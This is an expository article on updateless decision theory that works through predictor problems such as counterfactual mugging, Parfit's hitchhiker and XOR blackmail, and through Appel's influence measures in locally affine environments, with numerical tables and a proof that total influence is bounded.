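# Do updateless decision procedures keep honouring early commitments? Influence measures and dynamic consistency

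## Updateless procedures, early commitments and dynamic consistency

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. On the standard account, the agent revises its probabilities after every observation and then takes the action that looks best under the revised probabilities. An updateless procedure instead ranks actions by the prior, the probabilities the agent had before it observed anything, and uses observations only to find which part of the plan applies now. Wei Dai set out the first procedure of this kind in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009. Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post does not yet use the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT).

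An agent knows least at the beginning, so if the plan that looked best then settles every later choice, the agent may have to keep following its least informed judgement for as long as it exists. Whether it does varies between procedures and environments, because it depends on how much the agent's later actions influence what it observes early on (or in other branches of events) and on how probable the later situation was under the prior. If a situation was likely to arise and the action there has little influence elsewhere, the updateless choice is the action that makes that situation go well. But if the situation was a remote possibility and the influence is large, the effects elsewhere determine the choice, and later knowledge may do little to change it.

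### Histories, policies and the prior

An agent acts and then receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. A history is the sequence of observations it has received so far, and each incomplete history is a situation in which the agent may act. Histories form a tree. Its root is the empty history, ∅, and each new observation leads to a longer history. With two possible observations at each step and three steps, the tree has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories at which the agent acts and 8 complete histories at the tips.

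A policy is a rule that gives, for every history, the probability of each action there. If the agent has two actions and never randomises, the small tree above allows 2⁷ = 128 policies. The environment supplies the other half of the story: for each history and each policy, it fixes the probability of every possible next observation. Multiplying these probabilities along a path gives the probability of a complete history h under a policy π, written P(h | π). A utility function U assigns a number to each complete history, and the expected utility of the policy is the weighted sum

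EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), taken over all complete histories h.

Actions have no utility of their own in this set-up. Paying ten dollars matters because the lighter wallet shows up in a later observation.

In an ordinary decision problem, the next observation depends only on what the agent has actually done so far. In a policy-dependent environment, which is more general, it may depend on what the agent would do in any situation, including one that never arises. For example, if a bank lends only to people who would repay, whether someone gets a loan depends on how they would act once they had the money.

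An agent that never updates its beliefs can still respond to evidence. Dai shows this with an urn of five red and five white balls. The agent predicts each draw, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. The plan with the highest expected score gives red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw and 4/9 on the second if the first ball was red, which are the same probabilities that ordinary Bayesian updating gives.

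A short argument explains the agreement. Pick one history h and split the expected utility of a policy into the part that runs through h and the part that does not:

EU = P(h) · V(h) + R.

Here P(h) is the probability of reaching h, V(h) is the expected utility once the agent is there, and R is the contribution of all the other branches. Suppose the agent's action at h changes only V(h). Then P(h) and R are constants, and as long as P(h) is above zero, the action with the highest prior expected utility also has the highest V(h), so an updating agent would pick it too. Updateless and updating agents can choose differently only if the action at h also changes P(h) or R, which requires something elsewhere in the tree to depend on what the agent would do at h.

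### Binding oneself, and acting as if bound

An agent is dynamically consistent if its earlier self never wants to restrict the free choice of its later self. A LessWrong reference page on UDT describes a test in which the agent gets an early chance to commit. If the agent ever strictly prefers a choice other than the one it would make in the moment, it is dynamically inconsistent.

People often fail this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who means to save for retirement but, each time she could save, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence. She can protect her plan by signing up for automatic deposits with a penalty for early withdrawal. Odysseus went further and had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not later steer towards the Sirens.

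The worker fails the test because her preferences shift as the indulgence gets closer, but an agent whose preferences stay the same can fail it too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that follows causal decision theory, which ranks an action by what it brings about through ordinary cause and effect. The agent is about to face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets nothing. Before the copying, the agent would gladly rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and each would get 2. After the copying, its move has no causal effect on the copy's, so it defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1.

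An agent can bind itself by rewriting itself. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent that does this will do well in problems of this type that begin after the rewrite, but will still do badly in those that began before it. The agent can also get the benefit without binding itself, by working out at the moment of choice what it would have bound itself to do, and doing that. Here, an early commitment is an action at a later history that the agent's early self would have bound itself to, whether or not any binding took place.

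Philosophers disagree about whether acting this way is rational. The standard test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You receive the money before it is time to drink, and you may not arrange penalties for not drinking or hire a hypnotist. By the afternoon, drinking would only make you ill, and someone who foresees this will find it hard to form the intention. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that a rational agent who did well to adopt the plan will stick to it and drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others find that conclusion wholly counter-intuitive and count it against the view.

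*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's 2018 review of a close relative of UDT, takes the opposing side in a similar case. A predictor has put a million dollars in a transparent box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone, and a second transparent box holds a thousand. The reviewer accepts that people who take one box mostly leave with a million and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand, but holds that taking both is the rational choice because it guarantees a thousand dollars more than the alternative. Calculating average gains will not settle that dispute, but it does show which policy gains more on average under the prior, and an updateless procedure needs only that to choose.

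### Three problems with a predictor

Researchers test decision procedures on a small set of problems, most of which feature Omega, an honest being that predicts the agent's choices almost without error.

In counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $100, provided it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega has explained all this. Paying now costs $10 and brings nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), where the sums are $100 and $10,000 and the expected gain is $4,950.

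The result holds even if the predictor is imperfect. If Omega is right with probability q, the payer averages 50q − 5 dollars and the refuser averages 50(1 − q), so paying yields more on average when q exceeds 0.55. With Nesov's larger prize, the threshold falls to 0.505.

Nesov also distinguished binding yourself from acting as if bound. Someone who knew of the game beforehand could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they failed to hand over the $100. In the problem itself, though, you hear of the game only after the coin has landed, when no contract is possible, so whether you pay depends entirely on how you reason.

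Causal decision theory fails the consistency test here, and so does its main rival, evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the news of having taken it would be. According to LessWrong, a causal agent would agree to pay if asked before Omega scanned it, because its decision would then affect the scan. If asked after the scan, it would refuse, even if it had not yet seen the coin. An evidential agent would agree at any point before seeing the coin, and refuse afterwards. Both results assume that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may pay under either theory.

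Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, places the prediction in the agent's own past. You are dying in the desert, and Omega will drive you to town only if it predicts that you will pay $10,000 on arrival. Once you are safe in town, paying seems to gain you nothing. But if Omega predicts perfectly, people who would refuse to pay never get there. If your life is worth V dollars to you, the paying policy is then worth V − 10,000 and the refusing policy is worth nothing. If V is a million and the driver predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, the expected values are $980,100 for payers and $10,000 for refusers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), lists this as a problem on which causal and evidential decision theory both lose.

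XOR blackmail shows that an updateless agent does not pay everyone who asks. Your house has termites with probability 1 per cent, and repairs would cost $10,000. Omega sends you a letter saying it has predicted that either your house has termites or you will send $100, but not both. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for exactly one of two.) If you would pay on receiving the letter, it comes whenever the house is sound, which is 99 per cent of the time. You lose an average of $99 in payments and $100 in repairs, or $199 in all. If you would refuse, the letter comes only when there are termites, and you lose just the average of $100 in repairs.

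An evidential agent pays, and the split into P(h), V(h) and R shows where it goes wrong. Let h be the arrival of the letter. V(h) is −100 for payers and −10,000 for refusers, so an agent that considers only V(h) pays. But P(h) is 0.99 for payers and 0.01 for refusers. Refusers get the letter only when their houses are infested, which is the only reason their results look so bad once it has come. Paying does not affect whether a house has termites. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant with larger sums, in which a trading program faces a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the blackmailer wants $100 million. On their numbers, a paying program loses $100.2 million on average and a refusing one loses $0.6 million. Causal agents refuse in this problem, so neither of the two standard theories gives the updateless answer in all three problems.

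In *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* (2024), part of a series that develops a procedure for agents with limited computing power, Alex Appel names three kinds of effect found in these cases. Causal effects are the ordinary effects of an action on the future. Retrocausal effects are effects on the agent's own past. For example, the hitchhiker's payment in town affects whether the rescue came, and the policy of refusing Omega's letter makes the letter rare. Acausal effects are effects on branches the agent is not in. In counterfactual mugging, the chance of tails is one half whatever the agent does, but a policy of paying raises the contribution of the heads branch from nothing to $50.

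Dai pictured the world as a program that calls the agent's decision code as a subroutine. Omega's prediction is another part of the same program that examines that code. The output the agent chooses for a given input therefore bears on both the prediction and the act, even if the prediction was made years earlier, although nothing physical travels backwards in time.

### UDT1.0 and UDT1.1

Each of the three problems has a single decision point. When a problem has several, it matters whether the agent optimises one action at a time or the whole policy together.

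Dai's 2009 procedure, now called UDT1.0, chooses one action at a time. At history h it picks the action a that maximises E[U | π(h) = a], the expected utility under the prior given that the agent's policy assigns a to h. The agent's actions at other histories enter the calculation only through its beliefs about them.

In 2010 Dai found that this can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, illustrate the failure with two buttons. An agent presses red or green, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again, knowing that this is the second round. It gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it believes with probability p that its other self presses red. Red is then worth 5p and green 10(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is above 2/3. Its other self reasons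 the same way, so both press red and the belief turns out to be correct. Neither self can do better by changing only its own choice, but the agent gets $5 when it could have had $10.

UDT1.1 fixes this by comparing whole policies. At the start, it finds the policy π with the highest EU(π), and at each history it takes the action that π prescribes. In the buttons problem, there are four deterministic policies, worth 10, 5, 0 and 0, and it chooses the one worth 10. UDT1.1 is dynamically consistent almost by construction, since every later action follows the plan that the early self ranked highest.

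Choosing a complete policy in advance is also computationally infeasible. With two observations, two actions and only ten steps, there are 1,023 histories at which to act, and so 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, a number with 308 digits. An agent of any realistic size could not search through them all, and it would have to do so at the start, when it knew least about the world.

### When an early commitment is worth keeping

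Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason to prefer choosing by policy. An agent that selects a whole policy can always select the one that reproduces an updating agent's behaviour, but the reverse is not always possible. Policy selection therefore never does worse when policies are scored by the prior. The worry about lock-in arises from this reliance on the prior.

The hitchhiker case is the best argument for keeping early commitments. Someone who would feel free to drop them on reaching safety is left in the desert. Any reform of UDT that simply released later selves from earlier plans would lose the benefit of being rescued. An early self's ignorance does not by itself make its plan bad, since a policy can specify different actions depending on what the agent later learns.

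Other commitments are only as good as the beliefs behind them. Readers replying to *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, a being that gives money only to people who would have refused Omega, and to all of them. Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and No-mega's gift is $100. A policy of paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100p. One reader calculated that paying is better only when p is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An agent whose prior puts p at 40 per cent will refuse Omega even though it can see that No-mega has not appeared. That refusal is part of a good policy if 40 per cent was a sound estimate, but if the estimate was a blunder, the agent is giving up an average of $45 a game because of a being it had no reason to expect.

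A small change to the coin game shows when later evidence can undo such a blunder. In this version, the prior gives probability 0.9 to an honest Omega and 0.1 to a fraud who asks for $10 on tails and pays nothing on heads. The coin lands tails, and the agent then receives proof that it is dealing with the fraud, which never appears when Omega is honest. If an honest Omega would have based its prediction on how the agent answers a request made without such proof, the agent's action after seeing the proof affects only its own money. An updateless agent therefore keeps its $10, as an updating one would.

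Now suppose the agent's prior included the belief that an honest Omega pays on heads only if the agent would hand over the money even despite such proof. The history "tails, then proof" has a prior probability of 0.1 × ½ = 0.05, so paying there costs 50 cents on average. It also secures $100 in a branch with a prior probability of 0.9 × ½ = 0.45, which is worth $45 on average. The agent therefore pays a man it knows to be a fraud, and if there never was an honest Omega, it has lost $10 for nothing. Better proof would not have changed its choice, because the plan already covered the case in which the agent was certain. Only a different prior would have done so, since the agent refuses if the initial probability of an honest Omega is below 1/11.

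## Describing the environment and measuring influence between situations

The hitchhiker's chance of a lift depends on what she would do in town, even though she may never get there. Measuring the strength of such a dependence requires a description of the environment that includes it.

The function e(h, π) gives the probability of each possible next observation when the agent is at history h and its policy is π. The input π is the whole policy, including its entries for histories on other branches. When the only possible observations are 0 and 1, e(h, π) stands for the probability of observing 1.

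Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, use similar models. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) let both the rewards and the next state of the world depend directly on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one example, a self-driving car tests a careful and an aggressive style by picking one at random each morning. Other drivers do not know which style it has picked, so they treat it the same every day, and the experiment will probably favour careful driving. But the experiment misses how other drivers would respond to a policy of careful driving. Once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, some drivers will cut in on them, and the self-driving cars' journeys will take longer.

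Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, use environments that can simulate the agent and respond to its hypothetical behaviour. They argue that an agent has to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments.

### Why the general case is too large

So far, e can depend on the policy in any way. A full description therefore needs a separate number for every pair of a history and a policy. For the three-step tree of the previous section, that makes 7 × 128 = 896 numbers. For the ten-step tree, with its 1,023 decision points and 2¹⁰²³ policies, the count has 311 digits. With |A| actions, |O| observations and n steps, the total is roughly |O|ⁿ⁺¹ · |A|^(|O|ⁿ). This growth is double-exponential, because the exponent grows exponentially with n. Randomised policies would add still more numbers,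 since a general environment could respond quite differently to a 60 per cent chance of paying than to a 59 per cent chance.

Even with unlimited storage, an agent could not learn which policy to follow in such a large class of environments. For every policy, there is an environment that rewards agents who follow it in every situation and punishes all other agents. An agent that had tried 100 of the 128 policies in the small tree and failed each time would have no evidence about which of the remaining 28 was right. Appel attributes much of the slow progress on updateless decision theory to this problem. Learning theorists have long known that no method does well in every environment, and they get useful guarantees by assuming a narrower class.

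### Effects that add up

Appel's narrower class contains the environments in which changing an action has the same effect on the next observation's probability whatever the policy does elsewhere. Functions with this property are affine, which means that they consist of a constant plus a weighted sum of their inputs. With two actions, 0 and 1, let π(b′) be the probability that the policy takes action 1 at history b′. The probability that the next observation at history b is 1 then has the form

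e(b, π) = c + Σ s_b(b′) · π(b′), summed over all decision points b′.

The constant c, which can differ from one b to another, is the probability of observing 1 under the policy that takes action 0 everywhere. Each weight s_b(b′) gives the effect of switching from action 0 to action 1 at b′.

A predictor who is sometimes wrong fits this form. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, study one in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take an opaque box alone or take a transparent box as well. In their version the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone and nothing otherwise. If the agent takes the opaque box alone with probability p, a predictor of accuracy α expects it to do so with probability

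(1 − α) + (2α − 1) · p.

The weight on p is 2α − 1, which is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for one that guesses at random. At an accuracy of 51.5 per cent it is 0.03, so an agent that switches from taking both boxes to taking one raises the chance of a full box by three percentage points. The switch gives up the $1 in the transparent box and gains 10 × (2α − 1) dollars on average, so it increases the agent's expected winnings when the accuracy is above 55 per cent. Aryal and colleagues found the same threshold in simulations, with an agent that knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

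Ordinary decision problems also fit if each observation records the action the agent has just taken. The history then includes the agent's earlier actions, so the next observation depends only on the action at the current history, and every other weight is zero.

Writing a general environment as a sum shows what the restriction leaves out. *On the sum of L1 influences* (Bačkurs and Bavarian, 2013) starts from the standard result that any function of several two-valued inputs is a sum of products of those inputs, with one term for each subset. Seven decision points have 128 subsets. An affine function keeps only the constant and the seven single-input terms, and drops the 120 terms in which two or more decisions interact.

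This restriction makes the description much smaller. Each history needs one constant and one weight per decision point, so the three-step tree takes 7 × 8 = 56 numbers instead of 896. The ten-step tree takes 1,023 × 1,024 = 1,047,552, which any laptop can store. In general the count is about |A| · |O|²ⁿ⁺¹, which is still exponential. In a binary tree, each further step multiplies it by about four, and twenty steps take about 1.1 trillion numbers. The restriction therefore makes small cases workable but does not by itself produce a procedure that an agent could run over a long life.

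Appel defines two versions of the restriction. In a strong locally affine environment, the formula gives a valid probability for every policy. In a locally affine environment, the values for the possible observations must still add to 1, but some may be negative or greater than 1. For example, the formula 0.8π(∅) + 0.7π(1) gives a valid probability for a policy that takes action 1 in only one of the two situations. For a policy that takes action 1 in both, observation 1 gets a value of 1.5 and observation 0 gets −0.5. The looser version is useful because approximations to more complicated environments often have this form.

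The word "locally" means that the restriction applies to one observation at a time. The probability of a whole path is a product of several such formulas, so expected utility need not be affine even when every step is.

### Every influence in a small tree

The weight s_b(b′) is the signed influence of the action at b′ on what the agent observes at b. Its absolute value, m_b(b′) = |s_b(b′)|, is the influence measure. This is a measure in the mathematical sense, since it distributes influence over the tree as a probability distribution distributes probability over a set, but the amounts need not add up to 1.

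A two-step version of the hitchhiker problem is small enough to work out in full. The traveller starts beside the road, at the empty history ∅, where she can wave (action 1) or save her strength (action 0). Then a car takes her to town (observation 1) or she stays stranded (observation 0). In town, at history 1, she can pay $10,000 (action 1) or refuse (action 0), and she ends up with a lighter wallet (1) or a full one (0). If she is stranded, at history 0, she can walk (action 1) or stay put (action 0), and help reaches her (1) or does not (0).

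At most one car passes. With probability 0.8, the driver is a predictor who takes no notice of waving and is right 95 per cent of the time about whether she would pay. The formula from Newcomb's problem means that he stops with probability 0.05 + 0.9π(1). With probability 0.1, the driver is an ordinary motorist who does not care about money and stops with probability 0.5, or 0.8 if she waves. Otherwise no car comes. Her chance of a lift is

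0.8 × [0.05 + 0.9π(1)] + 0.1 × [0.5 + 0.3π(∅)] = 0.09 + 0.03π(∅) + 0.72π(1).

If she is stranded, help reaches her with probability 0.3 if she stays put and 0.1 if she walks. A search pilot, who is a perfect predictor, flies only for people who would have paid the driver. His flying adds 0.1 to her chance of help whether she stays or walks. Her chance of help is therefore 0.30 − 0.20π(0) + 0.10π(1). In town, her wallet gets lighter exactly when she pays. The table gives the constant and the signed influences for all three observations.

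| Next observation | Constant | Waving (at ∅) | Walking (at 0) | Paying (at 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift to town (after ∅) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Help arrives (after 0) | 0.30 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lighter wallet (after 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Someone who did not know the formulas could fill in the table by testing four policies. The policy that takes action 0 everywhere gives the constants. Each of the other three policies switches a single action to 1, and subtracting the constants from its results gives one column of influences. For example, a traveller who would pay but neither waves nor walks gets a lift with probability 0.81, so the influence of paying on getting a lift is 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72.

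The 0.03 in the first row means that waving raises her chance of a lift by three percentage points. Being willing to pay raises it by 72 points, and this effect is retrocausal because she would pay only after the lift. In the second row, walking lowers her chance of help by 20 points, but its influence measure is 0.20 because the measure ignores direction. The 0.10 beside it is an acausal effect, since what she would do in town changes her prospects on a branch where she never reaches town. The other three nonzero entries, for waving, walking and the effect of paying on her wallet, are ordinary causal effects.

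Because the environment is affine, these numbers hold whatever else she does. A traveller who waves and walks gets a lift with probability 0.12 if she would refuse to pay and 0.84 if she would pay, so the difference is again 0.72. Influence in one direction implies nothing about influence in the other. Paying has an influence of 0.72 on the observation beside the road, but waving has no influence on what happens to her wallet in town.

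The environment is also strong. Across all policies, the chance of a lift stays between 0.09 and 0.84, and the chance of help between 0.10 and 0.40. Keeping every formula within these limits restricts the total influence on any one observation.

An influence measure gives the size of a shift in probability but doesn't account for how much the outcomes matter. The largest entry in the table concerns a wallet, but the traveller may well care more about the three percentage points that waving adds to her chance of a lift. With more than two actions or observations, one number per pair of histories isn't enough, because switching from one to another can move probability among several outcomes at once. The general definition is more complicated but serves the same purpose.

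### Using a tangent when effects interact

The two drivers' contributions add up because only one of them can come along. Effects that have to occur together multiply instead. Suppose that the predictor is now certain to drive past and no one else will. He notices the traveller with probability 0.5, or 0.9 if she waves, and he stops only if he notices her and also expects her to pay. Her chance of a lift becomes

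[0.5 + 0.4π(∅)] × [0.05 + 0.9π(1)] = 0.025 + 0.02π(∅) + 0.45π(1) + 0.36π(∅)π(1).

The last term makes the formula non-affine. Willingness to pay now adds 45 percentage points for a traveller who sits still and 81 for one who waves, so no single number describes its influence.

Terms like this are common when someone simulates an agent several times. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study players who cannot tell some of their situations apart, such as an agent that acts both in the real world and in another agent's simulation of it. The expected payoff in such a game is a polynomial in the player's action probabilities, with a degree that can be as high as the largest number of decisions the player makes before the game ends. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy reaches a given expected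 payoff, so no known method solves every case quickly. An agent that tried to keep all the interaction terms could therefore face an impractical calculation.

Appel gets around this by linearisation, which replaces a curved function with its tangent at a chosen point. The point is the baseline policy π₀, the policy the agent expects to follow. Near it, the environment behaves approximately like

e(b, π₀) + Σ s_b(b′) · [π(b′) − π₀(b′)],

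where s_b(b′) is now the slope of e(b, π) with respect to π(b′), measured at the baseline. This expression is affine, so it defines influence measures in the same way as before. The only requirement is that the slopes exist.

Suppose the traveller expects to wave and to pay. At that baseline, her chance of a lift is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the influences of waving and paying are 0.38 and 0.81. The tangent is −0.335 + 0.38π(∅) + 0.81π(1). For a traveller who waves with probability 0.9 and would pay with probability 0.95, the tangent gives 0.7765, close to the true value of 0.7783. It is much less accurate further from the baseline. For a traveller who would do neither, the true chance is 0.025, but the tangent gives −0.335, which is not a probability. Linearising an environment can therefore produce one that is locally affine but not strong.

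The influences also depend on the baseline. If the traveller expects neither to wave nor to pay, the influence of waving falls from 0.38 to 0.02 and the influence of paying falls from 0.81 to 0.45, even though the road and the driver are the same.

Some environments have no tangent at certain points. A driver who could read the traveller's exact policy might stop only if her probability of paying were above one half. His response jumps at one half, so it has no slope there, and it is flat everywhere else. Bell and colleagues note that even someone with the agent's source code may be unable to extract exact action probabilities from it, but can always estimate them by running the code repeatedly. If the environment relies on such estimates, its response varies continuously with the policy.

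Even then, a tangent can miss an important effect. Suppose a driver simulates the traveller's decision in town three times and stops if she pays in at least two of the runs. If she pays with probability p, he stops with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the influence is the slope, 6p(1 − p). At a baseline of p = 0.5, the influence is 1.5, and the tangent runs from −0.25 at p = 0 to 1.25 at p = 1. At a baseline of p = 0 or p = 1, the influence is zero, because changing one run cannot change the majority. A traveller who was sure she would refuse would therefore calculate that paying has no effect on her chance of a lift, although a complete switch from refusing to paying raises it from zero to one.

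The usual mathematical definition of influence needs no baseline. Bačkurs and Bavarian average the size of the change in a function when one input switches, over all settings of the inputs. (They also divide by two, a convention left out here.) For the driver who simulates three times, a complete switch changes the outcome from 0 to 1, so the influence is 1. For the driver who must notice the traveller and also expect payment, the influence of paying is 0.63, the average of 0.45 and 0.81. In an affine environment, every switch of a given action has the same effect, so this average agrees with the influence measure.

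But averaging gives the same weight to policies the agent would never follow as to the one it will. 0.63 is too high for a traveller who sits still and too low for one who waves. The baseline gives the right local figure for either traveller if she has predicted her own behaviour correctly. She may have to make that prediction before deciding what to do, and the influences she calculates from it can then affect her decision.

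## Testing whether an early commitment still controls a later choice

To test whether an early commitment still controls a later choice, Appel compares influence with baseline probability. The baseline probability of a history b, written μ(b), is the prior probability that the agent reaches b if it follows its baseline policy. Every path starts at the empty history, so μ(∅) = 1, and μ never increases as a history gets longer.

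Let b′ be the agent's present history, and let m_∅(b′) be the influence of the present action on the very first observation. If m_∅(b′) is greater than μ(b′), the action's effect on the start of time governs the choice. Such a choice is a deferral, because the agent does what its first self would have wanted even if its present situation suffers. If μ(b′) is greater, the agent chooses mainly to make its present situation go well.

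For the traveller who may pay her driver once she is in town, willingness to pay has an influence of 0.72 on whether she gets the lift. If she expects neither to wave nor to pay, her baseline probability of reaching town is 0.09, and the test classifies her choice in town as a deferral. If she expects to do both, the baseline is 0.84 and the test classifies the choice as not a deferral, although the road and the driver are the same.

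### Where the comparison comes from

Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1, and that the agent switches from action 0 to action 1 at b′. At some other history b, the probability that the next observation is 1 changes by s_b(b′). Let V(b1) and V(b0) be the agent's expected utility after it observes 1 or 0 at b. The effect on overall expected utility that passes through b is then

μ(b) · s_b(b′) · [V(b1) − V(b0)].

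The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the size of the effect is at most μ(b) · m_b(b′). For example, if an action has an influence of 0.9 on an observation, and the agent has a 0.001 chance of being there to make it, the action can change expected utility by at most 0.0009 through that observation.

At the start of time μ is 1, so the effect that passes through the first observation is at most m_∅(b′). The action's ordinary effects all come after b′, so they matter only if the agent gets there, and they can change its expected utility from that point on by at most 1. Their total is therefore at most μ(b′). Appel's test compares these two upper limits, and the actual effects may be well below them.

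The traveller's case shows the difference. Suppose that her life is worth $1 million to her, that help saves her life if she is stranded, and that she expects to wave, to pay, and to stay put if no one picks her up. In town she has $990,000 worth of life and money left. Stranded, she has a 40 per cent chance of help, worth $400,000. Paying has three effects:

| Effect of paying | Calculation | Value |
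|---|---|---|
| More likely to get a lift | 0.72 × ($990,000 − $400,000) | $424,800 |
| More likely to get help if stranded | 0.16 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 | $16,000 |
| Less money in town | 0.84 × $10,000 | −$8,400 |

The sum is $432,400. This is only the slope at the baseline, because expected utility is not affine here even though each step is. Switching completely from refusing to paying raises her expected utility by $511,600. By either figure, the lift matters far more than the money. Yet the test compares 0.72 with 0.84 and classifies her choice as governed by her present situation.

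### What the test leaves out

The test fails for the traveller because it ignores stakes. Counterfactual mugging isolates the problem. The coin is fair whatever the agent would do, so paying on tails has no influence on the first observation, and m_∅(tails) is zero. Paying on tails only influences what happens after heads, where a perfect predictor gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid. That influence is 1 and the probability of heads is 0.5, so the weighted influence is 0.5. The probability of tails is also 0.5, so the comparison is a tie.

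The tie disappears when the effects are measured in money. Paying gains an average of $50 through the heads branch and costs an average of $5 through the tails branch, so the agent should pay. If the prize were $5 instead of $100, paying would gain an average of only $2.50 through the heads branch and the agent should refuse, even though the influence and the probability are 0.5 in both versions.

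If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, the test gives the wrong answer for every q between 0.55 and 1. The influence falls to 2q − 1, so the weighted influence is below 0.5, and an agent relying on the test alone would keep its $10. But paying is better whenever q is above 0.55, as before. At q = 0.6, for example, the weighted influence of 0.1 is worth $10, while the payment costs an average of $5.

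The unadjusted test also has a more systematic blind spot, which the traveller's numbers illustrate. Suppose that a situation arises directly from the first observation, that some action there makes the situation more likely, and that the baseline policy already includes that action. If the agent dropped the action, the probability of the situation would fall by m_∅(b′). In a strong locally affine environment, the resulting probability cannot be negative, so the original μ(b′) was at least m_∅(b′). The unadjusted test therefore never classes this choice as a deferral, however much the agent's survival depends on it.

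The fix is to include the stakes. Let K be the ratio of what the early observation is worth to what the present choice is worth. The early effect is larger when K · m_∅(b′) exceeds μ(b′). For the traveller, K is $590,000 / $10,000 = 59, and 59 × 0.72 is about 42.5, far above 0.84. In counterfactual mugging, where the influence falls on the heads branch, K is 10.

Appel presents the test as an approximation and notes that a full account would add up the influences on all histories, giving less weight to improbable ones. The unadjusted version is still useful for a long-run question. If K has a fixed upper limit and influence becomes vanishingly small relative to probability over the agent's life, then K · m_∅(b′) also eventually falls below μ(b′).

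### A limit on total influence

In a strong locally affine environment, the influences on any one observation add up to at most 1. Appel explains informally that if the total were too large, some policy would push the probability of the observation above 1 or below 0. The proof below and the derivations that build on it start from the definitions rather than from a published proof.

Take one history b and its formula c + Σ s_b(b′) · π(b′). Consider the policy that takes action 1 exactly where s_b(b′) is positive. It gives the formula its highest value, which is c plus the sum of the positive weights, and this can't exceed 1. Now consider the policy that takes action 1 exactly where s_b(b′) is negative. It gives the lowest value, which is c minus the combined size of the negative weights, and this can't be below 0. Subtract the lowest value from the highest. The constant cancels, and what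 remains is the sum of the sizes of all the weights:

Σ m_b(b′) = highest probability − lowest probability ≤ 1.

The same holds in the traveller's table. Her chance of a lift runs from 0.09 to 0.84, a range of 0.75, and the influences on it, 0.03 and 0.72, add up to the same amount. Her chance of help when stranded runs from 0.10 to 0.40, a range of 0.30, and the influences on it also add up to 0.30.

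The proof does not depend on the number of situations, so it covers every finite part of an infinite tree, and the total over the whole tree is also at most 1. The same limit on total influence on the first observation applies to an agent that lives for a million steps and to one that lives for three. At most 100 of an agent's situations can have an influence greater than 0.01.

*Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* gives a related result in game theory for groups whose members' actions affect a collective outcome. A player is pivotal if he can change the probability of the outcome by more than some threshold. The number of pivotal players has an upper limit that does not depend on the size of the group, and simple majority rule reaches that limit.

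For deferrals, however, the total influence has to stay small, not just the number of large influences. An action becomes a deferral when its influence exceeds the probability of its situation, and after a long history that probability can be far below any fixed threshold. Many influences below a threshold can still add up to a large total. Suppose that 101 people vote by tossing fair coins and the majority wins. Each has an influence of about 0.08, the chance that the other hundred split evenly, and the total is about 8. With 10,001 voters, each has an influence of only about 0.008, which is below a threshold of 0.01, but the total is about 80.

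Majority voting exceeds the limit of 1 because one vote's effect depends on the others. Filmus, Hatami and colleagues (2014), in *On the sum of the L1 influences of bounded functions*, bound how far such interactions can raise the total. The degree d of a function is the largest number of inputs that it multiplies together. They prove that when a bounded function is rescaled to take values between 0 and 1, its total influence is at most d² at every setting of the inputs. An affine function has degree 1, so its limit is again 1.

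The example of the driver who had to notice the traveller and also expect her to pay has d = 2. For a traveller who waves and pays, the two influences are 0.38 and 0.81. Their sum, 1.19, is more than an affine environment allows but well below the new limit of 4.

Filmus and colleagues improve on Bačkurs and Bavarian, whose limit on the average over all settings grew with the cube of d. An agent needs the stronger form of the new limit, which holds at each setting separately, because the agent measures influence at its own baseline and not at an average policy. Filmus and colleagues also show that no smaller limit would hold at every setting.

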